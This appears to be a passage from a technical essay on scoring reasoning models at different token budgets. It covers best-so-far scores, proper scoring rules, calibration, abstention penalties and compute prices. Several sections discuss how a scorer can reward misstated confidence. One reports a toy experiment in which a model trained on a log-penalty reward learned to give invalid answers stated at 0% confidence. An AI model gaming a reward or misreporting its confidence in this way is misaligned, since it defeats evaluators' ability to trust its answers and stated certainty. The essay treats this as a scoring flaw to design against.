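Studies differ on how much such perfect selection would gain. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, real accuracy stayed below that of an oracle, an imaginary rule that uses the correct answers to stop each trace at its first correct point. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* found that an oracle stopping rule would add at most 1.8 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 2.5 points for one with 7 billion. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, changes from right to wrong outnumbered changes from wrong to right beyond about 7,000 tokens. But that experiment added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to finish early, so it measured reasoning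 that the model would not have done by itself.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the quality curve as the expected value of the output the whole system returns at each budget, and notes that the curve may not rise as the budget grows. It reports separately on the pool of candidate answers the system generated. A best-so-far score belongs with the pool results, because it measures what a perfect selector could have picked.

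### Where the best answer so far is the right one to score

The index resembles the primal integral, an older measure from mathematical optimisation, where the best-so-far rule is sound. Solvers for mixed-integer programs handle problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many trucks to send from each depot. A solver usually finds a usable plan early and improves it, then spends much longer proving that no better plan exists. *Measuring the Impact of Primal Heuristics* (Berthold, 2012) introduced the primal integral to measure the value of finding good plans early.

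The primal integral is based on the gap in value between the best plan found so far and the best possible plan, as a fraction of the larger of the two values. The gap counts as 1 until the solver finds a plan. The integral is the sum of each gap multiplied by the time it lasted. Dividing it by the total time gives the average gap, which is also the expected gap if someone stops the solver at a random moment.

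Suppose the route planner's tour was 100 kilometres long for the first second, 84 for the next second, 76 for the next two and 72 for the last four, and the shortest possible tour is 70 kilometres. The gaps are then 30%, 16.7%, 7.9% and 2.8%, and the average gap over the eight seconds is 9.2%.

Scoring the best tour so far is fair here because the planner returns that tour when stopped. But a reasoning model that has produced two different answers to an AIME problem has no equally simple way to pick the better one.

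The primal integral also detected the effect of losing early solutions, which completion times mostly missed. When Berthold switched off the methods that the solver SCIP used to find early solutions, the average time to a proven optimum rose by only about 7%, but the average gap rose from 7.1% to 10.1%. Berthold also suggested a logarithmic time axis, on which a solution found twice as early counts as twice as good.

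GAMS, a maker of optimisation software, still uses the measure. Its *Expanding the Focus Introducing the MIPfeas Benchmark* (2026) compares solvers on 233 problems with a limit of 600 seconds each. In the October 2026 results, Nvidia's cuOpt averaged 0.067, much better than the 0.305 of HiGHS, an open-source solver. But HiGHS proved its solution optimal on 128 problems and cuOpt on only 86. A company would prefer cuOpt if it needed a workable plan within minutes and HiGHS if it needed the proof.

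### Unfinished answers

GAMS raised the penalty for having no solution from 1 to 2, reasoning that a business suffers more from having no plan than from having a poor one. Evaluators of language models face the same choice of penalty when a system can stop without an answer. Leaving those runs out of the average is the worst option, because the average then covers only the runs that produced an answer.

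In *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) treat these three outcomes separately at every budget. Their example uses three attempts by Qwen3-8B to find the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, which is 97. One attempt gave the right answer after 1,478 tokens, another gave a wrong answer, 353, after 3,032, and the third was still unfinished at 4,096. Accuracy among finished attempts falls from 100% at a limit of 2,000 tokens to 50% at 4,096, even though the share of all attempts with a correct answer is one third at both limits.

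Counting only the runs that are still going also distorts the quality curve. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* found that accuracy curves fell in six reasoning models because the set of remaining runs changed, while the runs still reasoning kept or improved their answers. Every point on the curve should therefore cover the same questions, using the final answer from any run that has already finished.

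### Training a model on the weighted score

*Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the sum of P(b) × Q(b) as a training objective. Its system, AnytimeReasoner, lets a model write a full reasoning trace, cuts it at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, and asks for short answers at each cut. Each answer scores 1 if correct and 0 if not, and the total reward weights the scores at each cut by the probability of stopping there.

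Suppose all four stops are equally likely. A trace that leads to a wrong answer at 2,000 tokens and correct ones from 4,000 onwards earns 0.75, while a trace that succeeds only at 8,000 earns 0.25. Ordinary training rewards both equally because it scores only the final answer. Rewarding answers at the earlier stops also helps show which part of the trace was useful. For each stretch of text, the training method adds up the rewards from later stops and subtracts a baseline based partly on the earlier ones. The stretch just before the answer became correct therefore gets most of the credit.

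They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,315 math problems and compared it with GRPO, a common method that rewards the finished answer. The table gives averages over five math benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy at 8,000 tokens | Average accuracy over 32 budgets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 | 39.8 |
| GRPO | 50.7 | 43.0 |
| AnytimeReasoner, thinking rewarded only at 8,000 tokens | 52.7 | 44.9 |
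| AnytimeReasoner, thinking rewarded equally at all stops | 52.5 | 46.0 |

Rewarding every stop gave the best average, 3.0 points above GRPO. But 1.9 of those points remained when the method rewarded the thinking only at the last stop, so they came from its other changes, mainly separate training at answering from unfinished traces and a less noisy estimate of which text deserved credit. The budget weights account for the other 1.1 points, and they barely lowered the score at 8,000 tokens. These figures all use the answers the model gave at each stop, so they don't share the Anytime Index's flaw.

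In *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking*, Rahman, Karim and colleagues (2026) objected that AnytimeReasoner trains a separate summariser to turn unfinished reasoning into an answer, so training can't use the summariser's errors to improve the reasoning, and that its budget probabilities stay fixed as the model improves. Their alternative uses one policy for thinking and answering and gives harder problems larger budgets during training. On the MATH benchmark, it scored 52.7% at 512 tokens, against 48.6% for AnytimeReasoner, and 71.8% at 4,096 tokens, against 70.1%.

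The first objection is only partly right. Qi and colleagues separated the two training signals but normally applied both to a single shared model, so practice at answering can still change how the model reasons. The comparison is also between different kinds of system. Rahman and colleagues' model is a contract system, which knows its budget in advance, while AnytimeReasoner is interruptible, and some of the advantage at 512 tokens may come from that difference. The largest gains, about 8 points on AIME, amount to two problems out of 24.

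### Partial credit

An average score can rise smoothly even when each answer scores either 0 or 1. For some tasks, an evaluator can also give a single answer partial credit. A trip planner might have to fit six cities into 18 days, with five days in Bucharest and a conference in Dublin on days 10 to 14. Zhang and colleagues scored such plans by the fraction of constraints they satisfied, so a plan's score could rise from 6 out of 10 to 8 and then 10 as the model reasoned.

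They rejected the benchmark's original measure, an exact match with a reference plan, because many trips have several valid plans. A plan that visited the cities in a different order could satisfy every constraint and still score zero. Their scoring program was fairly reliable. Two of the researchers checked its verdicts on 100 plans by hand and found them entirely correct for 95.

Their argument is against comparing plans with a single reference, but an evaluator can also mark a plan as valid only if it satisfies every constraint. This stricter score can separate planners that satisfy the same fraction of constraints. Suppose one planner satisfies eight of ten constraints in every plan, while another produces a perfect plan four times out of five and otherwise satisfies none. Both satisfy an average of 0.80 of the constraints, but the first never produces a valid plan and the second does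 80% of the time. A traveller willing to repair a draft might prefer the first planner, but one who has to book immediately needs the second, because a plan that misses the conference may be useless however many other constraints it satisfies.

Partial credit can show progress that a strict score mostly misses. *CurveBench* (2026) tests whether models can work out from a picture which closed curves lie inside which others and express the result as a tree. When the token limit for Qwen3-VL-8B rose from about 8,000 to 16,000, the share of entirely correct trees on the hard set rose from 4.6% to 7.9%. Node accuracy, which gives credit for parts of a tree, rose from 12.1% to 20.8%.

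A graded score can also fall with more reasoning. GPT-4o's trip plans satisfied the most constraints at a medium budget and slightly fewer at the largest, partly because the model revised valid plans and broke constraints it had already met. But the traveller states the constraints in the request, so a program could count how many each draft satisfies and keep the best one, as solvers do. A best-so-far score would be fair for a planner with such a program, as long as the evaluator tests the two together and counts the compute that the checks use.

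## How to score the confidence stated at each stop

The quality curve leaves out the confidence that a model states with each answer. Suppose the fault-finding model states how likely it is to have named the right line, and gives the same figure for every program at a given stop. It states 60% at 1,000 tokens, 70% at 2,000, 80% at 4,000 and 90% at 8,000. Its accuracy at those stops is 20%, 50%, 60% and 40%, so it is overconfident at every stop, and its confidence keeps rising after its accuracy starts to fall. An evaluator needs a score that measures how serious this overconfidence is, and that a model can't improve by misstating its estimate.

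### Why honesty gives the best Brier score

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, observed that weather forecasters often found it easier to work out how different forecasts would affect their score than to analyse the weather, and might then forecast something they didn't expect. To prevent this, Brier asked for probabilities and squared the gap between each probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Brier added the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so the scores in the 1950 paper are twice those from the version now common for yes-or-no questions.

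Suppose an answer has a true chance p of being right, and the model states a confidence c. The Brier score, which works as a penalty, is (1 − c)² if the answer is right and c² if it is wrong. The expected penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p − 2pc + c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The first term, p(1 − p), doesn't depend on the stated confidence, c. The second is zero when c equals p and positive otherwise. If a model estimates its chance as p, stating p therefore minimizes its expected penalty, which makes the score proper.

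Squaring the gap is essential. If the penalty were the plain gap, its expected value would be

p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c = p + (1 − 2p)c

This is a straight line in c. If p is above one half, the line slopes down and the best report is 100%. If p is below one half, the best report is 0%. Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, gives the example of a fair die in its *Scores FAQ*. On a linear score where higher is better, a forecaster who states the true 17% chance of rolling a six earns 0.72 on average, while one who states 5% earns 0.80. A score can also look accurate on ordinary data and still be open to gaming. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found this with language models that grade text.

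The logarithmic score is proper too. Its penalty is −ln c for a right answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, so the expected penalty is −p ln c − (1 − p) ln(1 − c), which is lowest at c = p. It differs from the Brier score mainly at the extremes. A wrong answer gets a log penalty of 4.6 if stated at 99% and 6.9 if stated at 99.9%, whereas the Brier penalties are 0.980 and 0.998. A single wrong answer stated at 100% makes the average log penalty infinite. Metaculus prefers log scores because it wants to reward good forecasts of rare but consequential events, and it limits yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%. An evaluator who uses the log score for a language model should set a similar limit in advance.

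John McCarthy described proper scores in general terms in 1956. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits him with characterising them for any finite set of outcomes, and Leonard Savage with using them in 1971 as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. In a letter, McCarthy (1981) recalled the problem as how to pay a weatherman so that he would reveal his actual probabilities and carry out the experiments his client would think worth their cost. The letter also mentions an error in the 1956 paper that affected the two-outcome case, which is the case that matters when answers are either right or wrong. Gneiting and Raftery (2005; journal version 2007) gave a rigorous proof that includes this case in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*.

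Their result can be shown on a graph. If the model always states 70%, its expected Brier penalty is 0.49 − 0.4p, a straight line in p. If it honestly states p, its expected penalty is p(1 − p), a curve that the line touches at p = 0.7 and lies above everywhere else. Apart from some technical conditions, every strictly proper penalty for yes-or-no questions comes from a curve that bends downwards like this one and the lines that touch it.

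The choice of curve determines which users the score suits best. One programmer may install a repair at 60% confidence, and another only at 99%. The Brier score weights all such thresholds equally, while the log score gives a 99% threshold about 25 times the weight of a 50% threshold. Both scores require a reference answer, but *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) showed that a later, better-informed forecast can sometimes be used in place of the true answer.

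### Where the fault-finding model loses points

The derivation splits the fault-finding model's Brier score at each stop into a part that an honest model with the same answers would also have and a part that comes from miscalibration.

| Stop (tokens) | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Honest part | Miscalibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 60% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.320 |
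| 2,000 | 50% | 70% | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.290 |
| 4,000 | 60% | 80% | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.280 |
| 8,000 | 40% | 90% | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.490 |

At 8,000 tokens, miscalibration accounts for slightly more than half the penalty. If the model's stated confidence there were 40% instead of 90%, its score would improve from 0.49 to 0.24 with the same answers.

A model that stated its true chance of being right would have a Brier score of 0.16 at the first stop, where it was right 20% of the time, and 0.25 at the second, where it was right 50% of the time. Lower is better, so the model would score better at the stop where it was less accurate, because its failures there were easier to predict. A model that always named a wrong line and stated 0% confidence would have a perfect Brier score, so evaluators have to report accuracy as well.

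For the same reason, Brier scores from easy and hard benchmarks aren't directly comparable. Meteorologists often use skill scores, which compare a forecaster's score with that of a simple reference forecast, such as the long-run frequency of rain. At 1,000 tokens, the fault-finding model's penalty is twice that of a model that always states 20%. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, but for the Brier score, the benefit of hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

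So far the model has given every program the same confidence, so its figures couldn't help a user tell good answers from bad ones. Suppose that at 4,000 tokens it instead states 90% for half the programs and 70% for the rest, and is right on 80% of the first group and 40% of the second. Its average confidence is still 80% and its accuracy still 60%, but its Brier score improves from 0.28 to 0.25. A standard decomposition, due to the meteorologist Allan Murphy, explains the change:

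Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration = 0.24 − 0.04 + 0.05

Uncertainty is the penalty for always stating the overall accuracy, 0.60, as the confidence. It equals 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy. Both groups are 0.20 away, so resolution is 0.04. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each group's stated confidence and its accuracy, (0.1² + 0.3²) ÷ 2 = 0.05. Miscalibration is slightly worse than before, but separating the two groups improves the score by more than this worsens it.

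Brier gave a similar example with ten rain forecasts. It rained three times, so forecasting 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.42 on Brier's doubled scale. The actual forecasts did better, scoring 0.19, because they distinguished the wet occasions from the dry ones.

### One score for the answer and the confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine accuracy and confidence in one score, which they proposed as a training reward. It gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the Brier penalty. Its expected value is

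p − [p(1 − p) + (c − p)²] = p² − (c − p)²

An honest model's expected score is therefore p². Because p² rises with p, the model gets its highest expected score by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true chance.

Suppose the model gives one line a 50% chance of containing the fault and another line 30%. If it states its confidence honestly, its expected joint score is 0.25 for naming the first line and 0.09 for naming the second. Under the Brier score alone, naming the second line would be better, because the expected penalty is 0.21 instead of 0.25.

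The model's joint scores at the four stops are −0.12, 0.21, 0.32 and −0.09. If its stated confidence matched its accuracy, they would be 0.04, 0.25, 0.36 and 0.16. The model is right twice as often at 8,000 tokens as at 1,000, but it is so overconfident at 8,000 that its score is barely higher. The joint score can't replace its two components, because a model with 46% accuracy and matching confidence would also score about 0.21, as this one does at the second stop, and a developer would need to know whether to work on the answers or the confidence.

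The joint score works only if a right answer is worth at least 1. If it were worth only 0.5, an honest answer with a 20% chance of being right would score 0.10 − 0.16 = −0.06 on average. The model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer labelled 0%, which would score 0.

Replacing the Brier penalty with the log penalty creates the same problem. The expected total for an honest answer is

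p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

At p = 0.2 this is 0.20 − 0.32 − 0.18, or about −0.30. An answer that is certain to be wrong, labelled 0%, again scores 0. The wrong answer remains the better choice until p reaches about 0.65, and the fault-finding model's accuracy is below that at every stop. Damani and colleagues trained a model on the log version in a toy task, and it almost always gave an invalid answer at 0% confidence. They did not see this on realistic questions.

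A fixed reward for being right can't remove the problem entirely, however large it is, because the log penalty has no upper limit. If the evaluator limits confidence to between 0.1% and 99.9%, a reward of about 6.9 is enough. But the accuracy term then dominates the total score, so the Brier version is simpler.

### Averaging over stops

An evaluator can average the Brier scores over the stops, using the same weights P(b) as for answer quality. With equal weights, the fault-finding model averages 0.345, compared with 0.22 for an honest model with the same answers. With the earlier usage shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% as weights, the fault-finding model averages 0.320.

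Gneiting and Raftery note that a sum of proper scores is also proper. If the evaluator fixes each stop's weight in advance, the confidence a model states can't change how much any stop counts, so honest reporting at every stop still gives the best expected total score.

Forecasting platforms also have to combine several forecasts of the same event, since people revise their forecasts while a question is open. Metaculus averages a user's score over the question's whole lifetime, and each forecast counts until the user changes it. In one of its examples, a question is open for five days and resolves as yes. The example uses a log score rescaled to give 0 for a forecast of 50% and 100 for a perfect one. A user who enters 40% on the second day, 70% on the third and 80% on the fifth gets daily scores of 0, −32, 49, 49 and 68, for an average of 27. Metaculus also has "spot" scores, which count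 only the forecast in place at a specified time, much like scoring a model at a single stop.

Averaging over time can reward dishonesty if the outcome affects the weights. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found this flaw in the scoring rule used by Good Judgment Open and related platforms, which averaged a forecaster's Brier score only until the question resolved. They considered an event with a 10% chance of happening after two weeks. Otherwise, the question resolves as no after a year. If the event happens, the forecast for the first two weeks makes up the whole score. If it doesn't, those two weeks make up only 2/52 of the score, and the forecaster can safely state 0% for the rest of the year. The part of the expected penalty that depends on the first forecast, c, is

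0.1(1 − c)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × c²

This is lowest at c = 0.74, so a forecaster who believes 10% gets the best expected score by stating 74%. Metaculus avoids the problem by scoring the days after an early resolution as zero and including them in the average.

An evaluator of reasoning models would make the same mistake by averaging only over the stops a model reached before it finished. Suppose another model's answer at 1,000 tokens, the first of four stops, is right 20% of the time. The model finishes before the next stop if that answer is right and continues through all four stops if it is wrong. Its confidence at 1,000 tokens then makes up the whole score when the answer is right but only a quarter of it when the answer is wrong. The model therefore scores best by reporting 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8/4), or 50%, even though its answer has only a 20% chance of being right. Carrying the finished answer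 and its confidence forward to every later stop removes this incentive to overstate confidence, because the first stop then always counts for a quarter of the score.

The model shouldn't choose which stops count, either. Sempere and Lawsen proved that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.16 can expect a worse average after forecasting any event with a true chance between 20% and 80%, even if they know that chance exactly. An honest version of the fault-finding model would get its best average by submitting only its answers at 1,000 tokens, where it is most often wrong.

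### Calibration error and its bins

An evaluator can also compare confidence with accuracy directly. Brier did this for 85 rain forecasts. When forecasters put the chance of rain below 20%, it rained 7% of the time, and when they put it at 80% or more, it rained only 50% of the time. Brier concluded that the forecasters should adjust their scale.

Expected calibration error reduces such a comparison to one number. The evaluator sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

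Calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

For the fault-finding model, each stop has one bin in use, and the errors are 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.50.

Calibration error can depend heavily on the width of the bins. Suppose a model states 62% for half its answers and 68% for the other half, and is right on 40% of the first half and 90% of the second. With ten equal bins, all the answers fall in the bin from 60% to 70%. Average confidence and accuracy are both 65%, so the calibration error is zero. With twenty bins, the two groups fall in different bins and the error is 0.22.

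Narrower bins contain fewer answers, though, so chance has more effect on the accuracy measured in each. For a perfectly calibrated model that states 70%, the average gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.11 over ten independent answers and about 0.01 over a thousand. An evaluator should report the number of bins and how many answers each contains, and check whether a different number of bins changes the conclusion.

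Calibration error also doesn't measure resolution. At 4,000 tokens, the fault-finding model has a calibration error of 0.20 whether it states 80% for every program or splits them into groups at 90% and 70%, but splitting them gives a better Brier score. A model can also appear calibrated by luck. Damani and colleagues tested a model that stated between 85% and 100% confidence on almost everything. It looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, because it happened to get about 90% of them right. Across six datasets it hadn't trained on, its answers with a stated confidence of 80–90% were right only about 30% of the time.

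Pooling the stops can hide errors in a similar way. If the fault-finding model stated 42.5% at every stop, its pooled calibration error would be zero, because its average accuracy is also 42.5%. But it would be overconfident by 22.5 points at 1,000 tokens and underconfident by 17.5 points at 4,000. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, caution that the standard Brier decompositions don't easily apply to forecasts that people update over time or that are weighted unequally. The simplest solution is to measure calibration separately at each stop.

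### Ways to obtain a confidence

The most direct method is to ask the model for a number right after its answer at a forced stop, on the same copy of the trace. For models that hadn't learned to state a confidence, Damani and colleagues added a sentence after the answer to announce that thinking time was over and begin a statement of confidence from 0 to 100, which the model completed.

Another method uses the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of its answer as it writes them. Damani and colleagues compared the two methods on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. They used a 7-billion-parameter model whose training had rewarded only correct answers, and they trained a second model of the same size to judge its answers. The ranking column gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so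 0.50 is no better than guessing.

| Source of confidence | Ranking | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number stated by the model | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Second model trained as a judge | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

The stated confidences were almost all between 90% and 100%, so they did not help find the errors. Token probabilities ranked the answers best but were almost as overconfident. Damani and colleagues explain that the model usually reaches an answer while reasoning, which makes the answer's tokens very probable when it writes them. The model was right 63% of the time, so stating 63% for every question would have given a Brier score of 0.23, better than either method's score and almost as good as the second model's.

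A developer could keep the ranking from the token probabilities and rescale the numbers to match accuracy on a separate set of questions, but such corrections may not carry over to new tasks. The second model's calibration error rose from 0.07 on HotpotQA to 0.24 on the six other datasets. Token probabilities also may not always rank answers better than stated numbers or be better calibrated. Damani and colleagues cite earlier work in which the stated confidence of models trained on human feedback was better calibrated than their probabilities.

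Token probabilities are easiest to interpret when the answer is a single token, such as an option letter. A code review can express the same finding in many ways, so the probability of one wording is weak evidence of whether the finding is right. One solution is to ask the model whether its finding is true or false and use the probability it gives to "true".

A third method is to run the model several times and measure how often its answers agree. If the model names the same line in seven of ten runs, the confidence in that line is 70%. This requires no access to token probabilities, but the evaluator has to decide when two differently worded answers mean the same thing. Measuring agreement also doesn't detect errors that the model makes on every run.

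When Damani and colleagues fixed an answer and averaged several confidence estimates for it, the Brier score improved only modestly because the estimates were usually close together. Comparing confidence across different answers can be more informative. On unfamiliar datasets, the average confidences their models gave to conflicting answers to the same question often added up to more than 100%, although at most one of the answers could be right.

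If the deployed system will set its confidence from the agreement between runs, every run counts against its budget, so a confidence based on ten runs of 2,000 tokens each should be plotted at 20,000 tokens.

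## How to score the choice to answer, abstain or keep working

At 8,000 tokens, the fault-finding model identifies the faulty line 40% of the time. A programmer who can undo a wrong repair in seconds may still want its answer, but one who would lose a day to a wrong repair may prefer no answer. To score the decision to answer, an evaluator therefore has to set a penalty for wrong answers.

### The threshold for answering

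Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstention (declining to answer) earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L. If the answer has a chance p of being right, giving it is worth on average

p − L(1 − p)

If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses L and abstaining scores 0, the model should answer when its chance p of being right is greater than L/(1 + L). With L = 0, it should always guess. With L = 1, it should answer when it is more likely to be right than wrong, and with L = 20, it needs a chance above 95.2%.

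If L is 1 and there is no penalty for compute, the fault-finding model's answers are worth −0.6, 0, +0.2 and −0.2 at its four stops. It should abstain at 1,000 and 8,000 tokens. But its stated confidence at those stops is 60% and 90%, so it would answer at both if it applied the 50% threshold to its stated confidence.

The model can gain more by answering some programs and abstaining on others. In the earlier variation at 4,000 tokens, it was right on 80% of one half of the programs and 40% of the other half. With L = 1, answering everything earns 0.20 per program and answering only the first half earns 0.30. The model was more confident in the half it did better on, but it stated 90% and 70% confidence for the two halves, so with a 50% threshold it would still answer everything and earn the lower score.

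### Abstention at different budgets

Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025), in *Is That Your Final Answer?*, first applied this scoring to reasoning budgets. They set the penalty for a wrong answer at 0 (Exam Odds), 1 (Jeopardy Odds) or 20 (High-Stakes Odds). Two models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, attempted the 30 problems of AIME 2024 at budgets from 500 to 8,000 tokens. The system gave an answer only if the probability the model assigned to the answer's tokens exceeded a threshold of 0, 50% or 95%.

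DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B improved about equally as the compute budget grew when they answered every question and wrong answers carried no penalty. With a penalty of L = 1 for wrong answers and a 95% confidence threshold, DeepSeek-R1-32B did much better at the larger budgets. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better, which ordinary accuracy doesn't measure. The experiment used only 30 problems, so a single wrong answer in place of an abstention lowers the average score by 0.03 when L is 1 and by 0.67 when L is 20.

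At the higher thresholds, accuracy among the answered questions sometimes fell as the budget grew. This can happen even if the model keeps every correct answer it had. Suppose that out of 100 problems, a model is confident enough to answer 10 at a small budget and gets 9 right. At a larger budget it answers 50 and gets 40 right. Its accuracy falls from 90% to 80% because the 40 problems it added are harder and it got only 31 of them right.

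The penalty determines whether those extra answers are worth having. With L = 1, the total score rises from 8 to 30. With L = 20, it falls from −11 to −160, and the model should have abstained on most of the problems it added. An evaluator should therefore report the penalty, the score and the share of questions answered at every stopping point.

A model can also reach high accuracy on the questions it answers by abstaining often. *I-CALM* (2026) tests for this by first letting the model abstain, then requiring its best guess on each question it skipped. The evaluator can then count how many right answers the model withheld. Suppose the fault-finding model, which is right on 60 of 100 programs at 4,000 tokens, abstains on 40 of the 100. If it would have been right on 24 of those 40, its choice of when to abstain was no better than random, and with L = 1 its total falls from 20 to 12. If it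 would have been right on only 10, its total rises to 40.

### Benchmarks that penalise wrong answers

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, scores models with L = 1. A model's score is its right answers minus its wrong ones, as a percentage of all questions, and abstentions and partly correct answers count as 0. Models are prompted to answer only if they are confident. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions. The best of the 36 models in the paper, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth with a score of 0.

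Scores have risen a great deal since. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version launched in October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon gave wrong answers to 11% of the questions it didn't get right, and its score implies that it answered about 59% of all questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Fable 5.1 is therefore ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon if wrong answers aren't penalized, but behind if a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains. With L = 20 both would score below zero, but the prompt did not mention such a heavy penalty, so the models could not adjust to it.

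Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), they tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. They described each penalty to the models as a reward for abstaining. For example, if abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer and an error earns nothing, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right, which is the same threshold as under a penalty of L = 3. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but all four still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9.

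The same experiment showed that scoring without penalties can discourage a useful change. Each model wrote two answers and abstained if the two answers disagreed. When the prompt didn't mention scoring, this method lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, but with L = 1, its score on the same answers rose from 0.43 to 0.52.

Abstaining more often doesn't show that a model is following the stated penalty. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line to the prompt that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by only 0.8 points. Without it, the same increase lowered the rate by 5.5 points, although a higher threshold should raise abstention.

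An evaluator can catch this by asking the same questions at several penalties for wrong answers. The model should never answer a question that it declined at a lower penalty. In Moon's tests, one model did this on 40% of questions.

A developer can also apply the threshold outside the model. Moon asked the models whether their own answers were true and rescaled the resulting probabilities to match accuracy. The system gave only answers whose rescaled probability was above the threshold. It answered 46% of questions at a 50% threshold and 4% at 90%. But when Moon fitted the rescaling on one set of trivia questions and applied it to a set about less popular subjects, the system scored worse at the 75% threshold than if it had never answered.

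### Adding a price for compute

Jurayj and colleagues did not penalize compute use, so a model in their tests lost no points for using its whole budget. An evaluator can add a penalty by subtracting a fixed amount from the score for each thousand tokens used. If a right answer is worth $10 to a company, and a thousand tokens cost it 30 cents in fees and delay, the penalty is 0.03 of the score for a right answer.

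| Stop (tokens) | L = 0, free | L = 0, price 0.03 | L = 0, price 0.06 | L = 1, free | L = 1, price 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 | −0.60 | −0.66 |
| 2,000 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.00 | −0.12 |
| 4,000 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.20 | −0.04 |
| 8,000 | 0.40 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.20 | −0.68 |

With L = 0, the best stop for the fault-finding model depends on the price of tokens. It is 4,000 tokens at prices below 0.05 and 2,000 tokens between 0.05 and 0.25. Above 0.25, no stop is worth the tokens it uses. The first two stops score the same at 0.05, because the ten extra points of accuracy equal the price of the 2,000 extra tokens. If the evaluator doesn't know what price users would accept, reporting these ranges is more helpful than picking one price.

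With L = 1 and a charge of 0.06 per 1,000 tokens, every stop in the table has a negative value, so the model should abstain without starting. But if it has already used 2,000 tokens, it should continue. Abstaining won't recover those tokens, and answering immediately is worth 0 on average, while continuing to 4,000 tokens adds a charge of 0.12 and leads to an answer worth 0.20. An evaluator should therefore count only the charges still to come when scoring the decision at a particular stop, but charge for all the tokens when scoring the system as a whole.

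### When another step is worth its cost

According to Horvitz, a system should stop when the expected gain from further computation no longer outweighs the resources it uses. Calculating that gain exactly requires considering every later chance to stop, so many systems look only one step ahead.

With L = 0 and a penalty of 0.03 per 1,000 tokens, going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens raises the fault-finding model's accuracy by 0.30 and adds a penalty of 0.03. Going on to 4,000 raises accuracy by 0.10 and adds 0.06 to the penalty. Going from there to 8,000 lowers accuracy by 0.20 and adds another 0.12. If the model looks one step ahead, it therefore stops at 4,000 tokens, which is the best stopping point in the table.

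Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, proved that looking one step ahead is optimal if checking progress uses no compute and a step that isn't worthwhile now can't become worthwhile later. This method fails when progress is flat for a while and then jumps. Suppose another model is right 20% of the time at both 1,000 and 2,000 tokens and 80% of the time at 4,000. Looking one step ahead, it would stop at 1,000 tokens with a net value of 0.17, although continuing to 4,000 would give 0.68.

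Hansen and Zilberstein worked backwards to decide when a system should stop computing and answer. They used records of past runs to estimate how likely an answer's quality is to change from one level to another with more computing. At the last possible stop, the system has to answer. At the stop before that, the method compares the value of answering immediately with the expected value of continuing, then repeats the comparison for each earlier stop. This produces a table, prepared in advance, that shows whether to stop or continue for each combination of time and quality.

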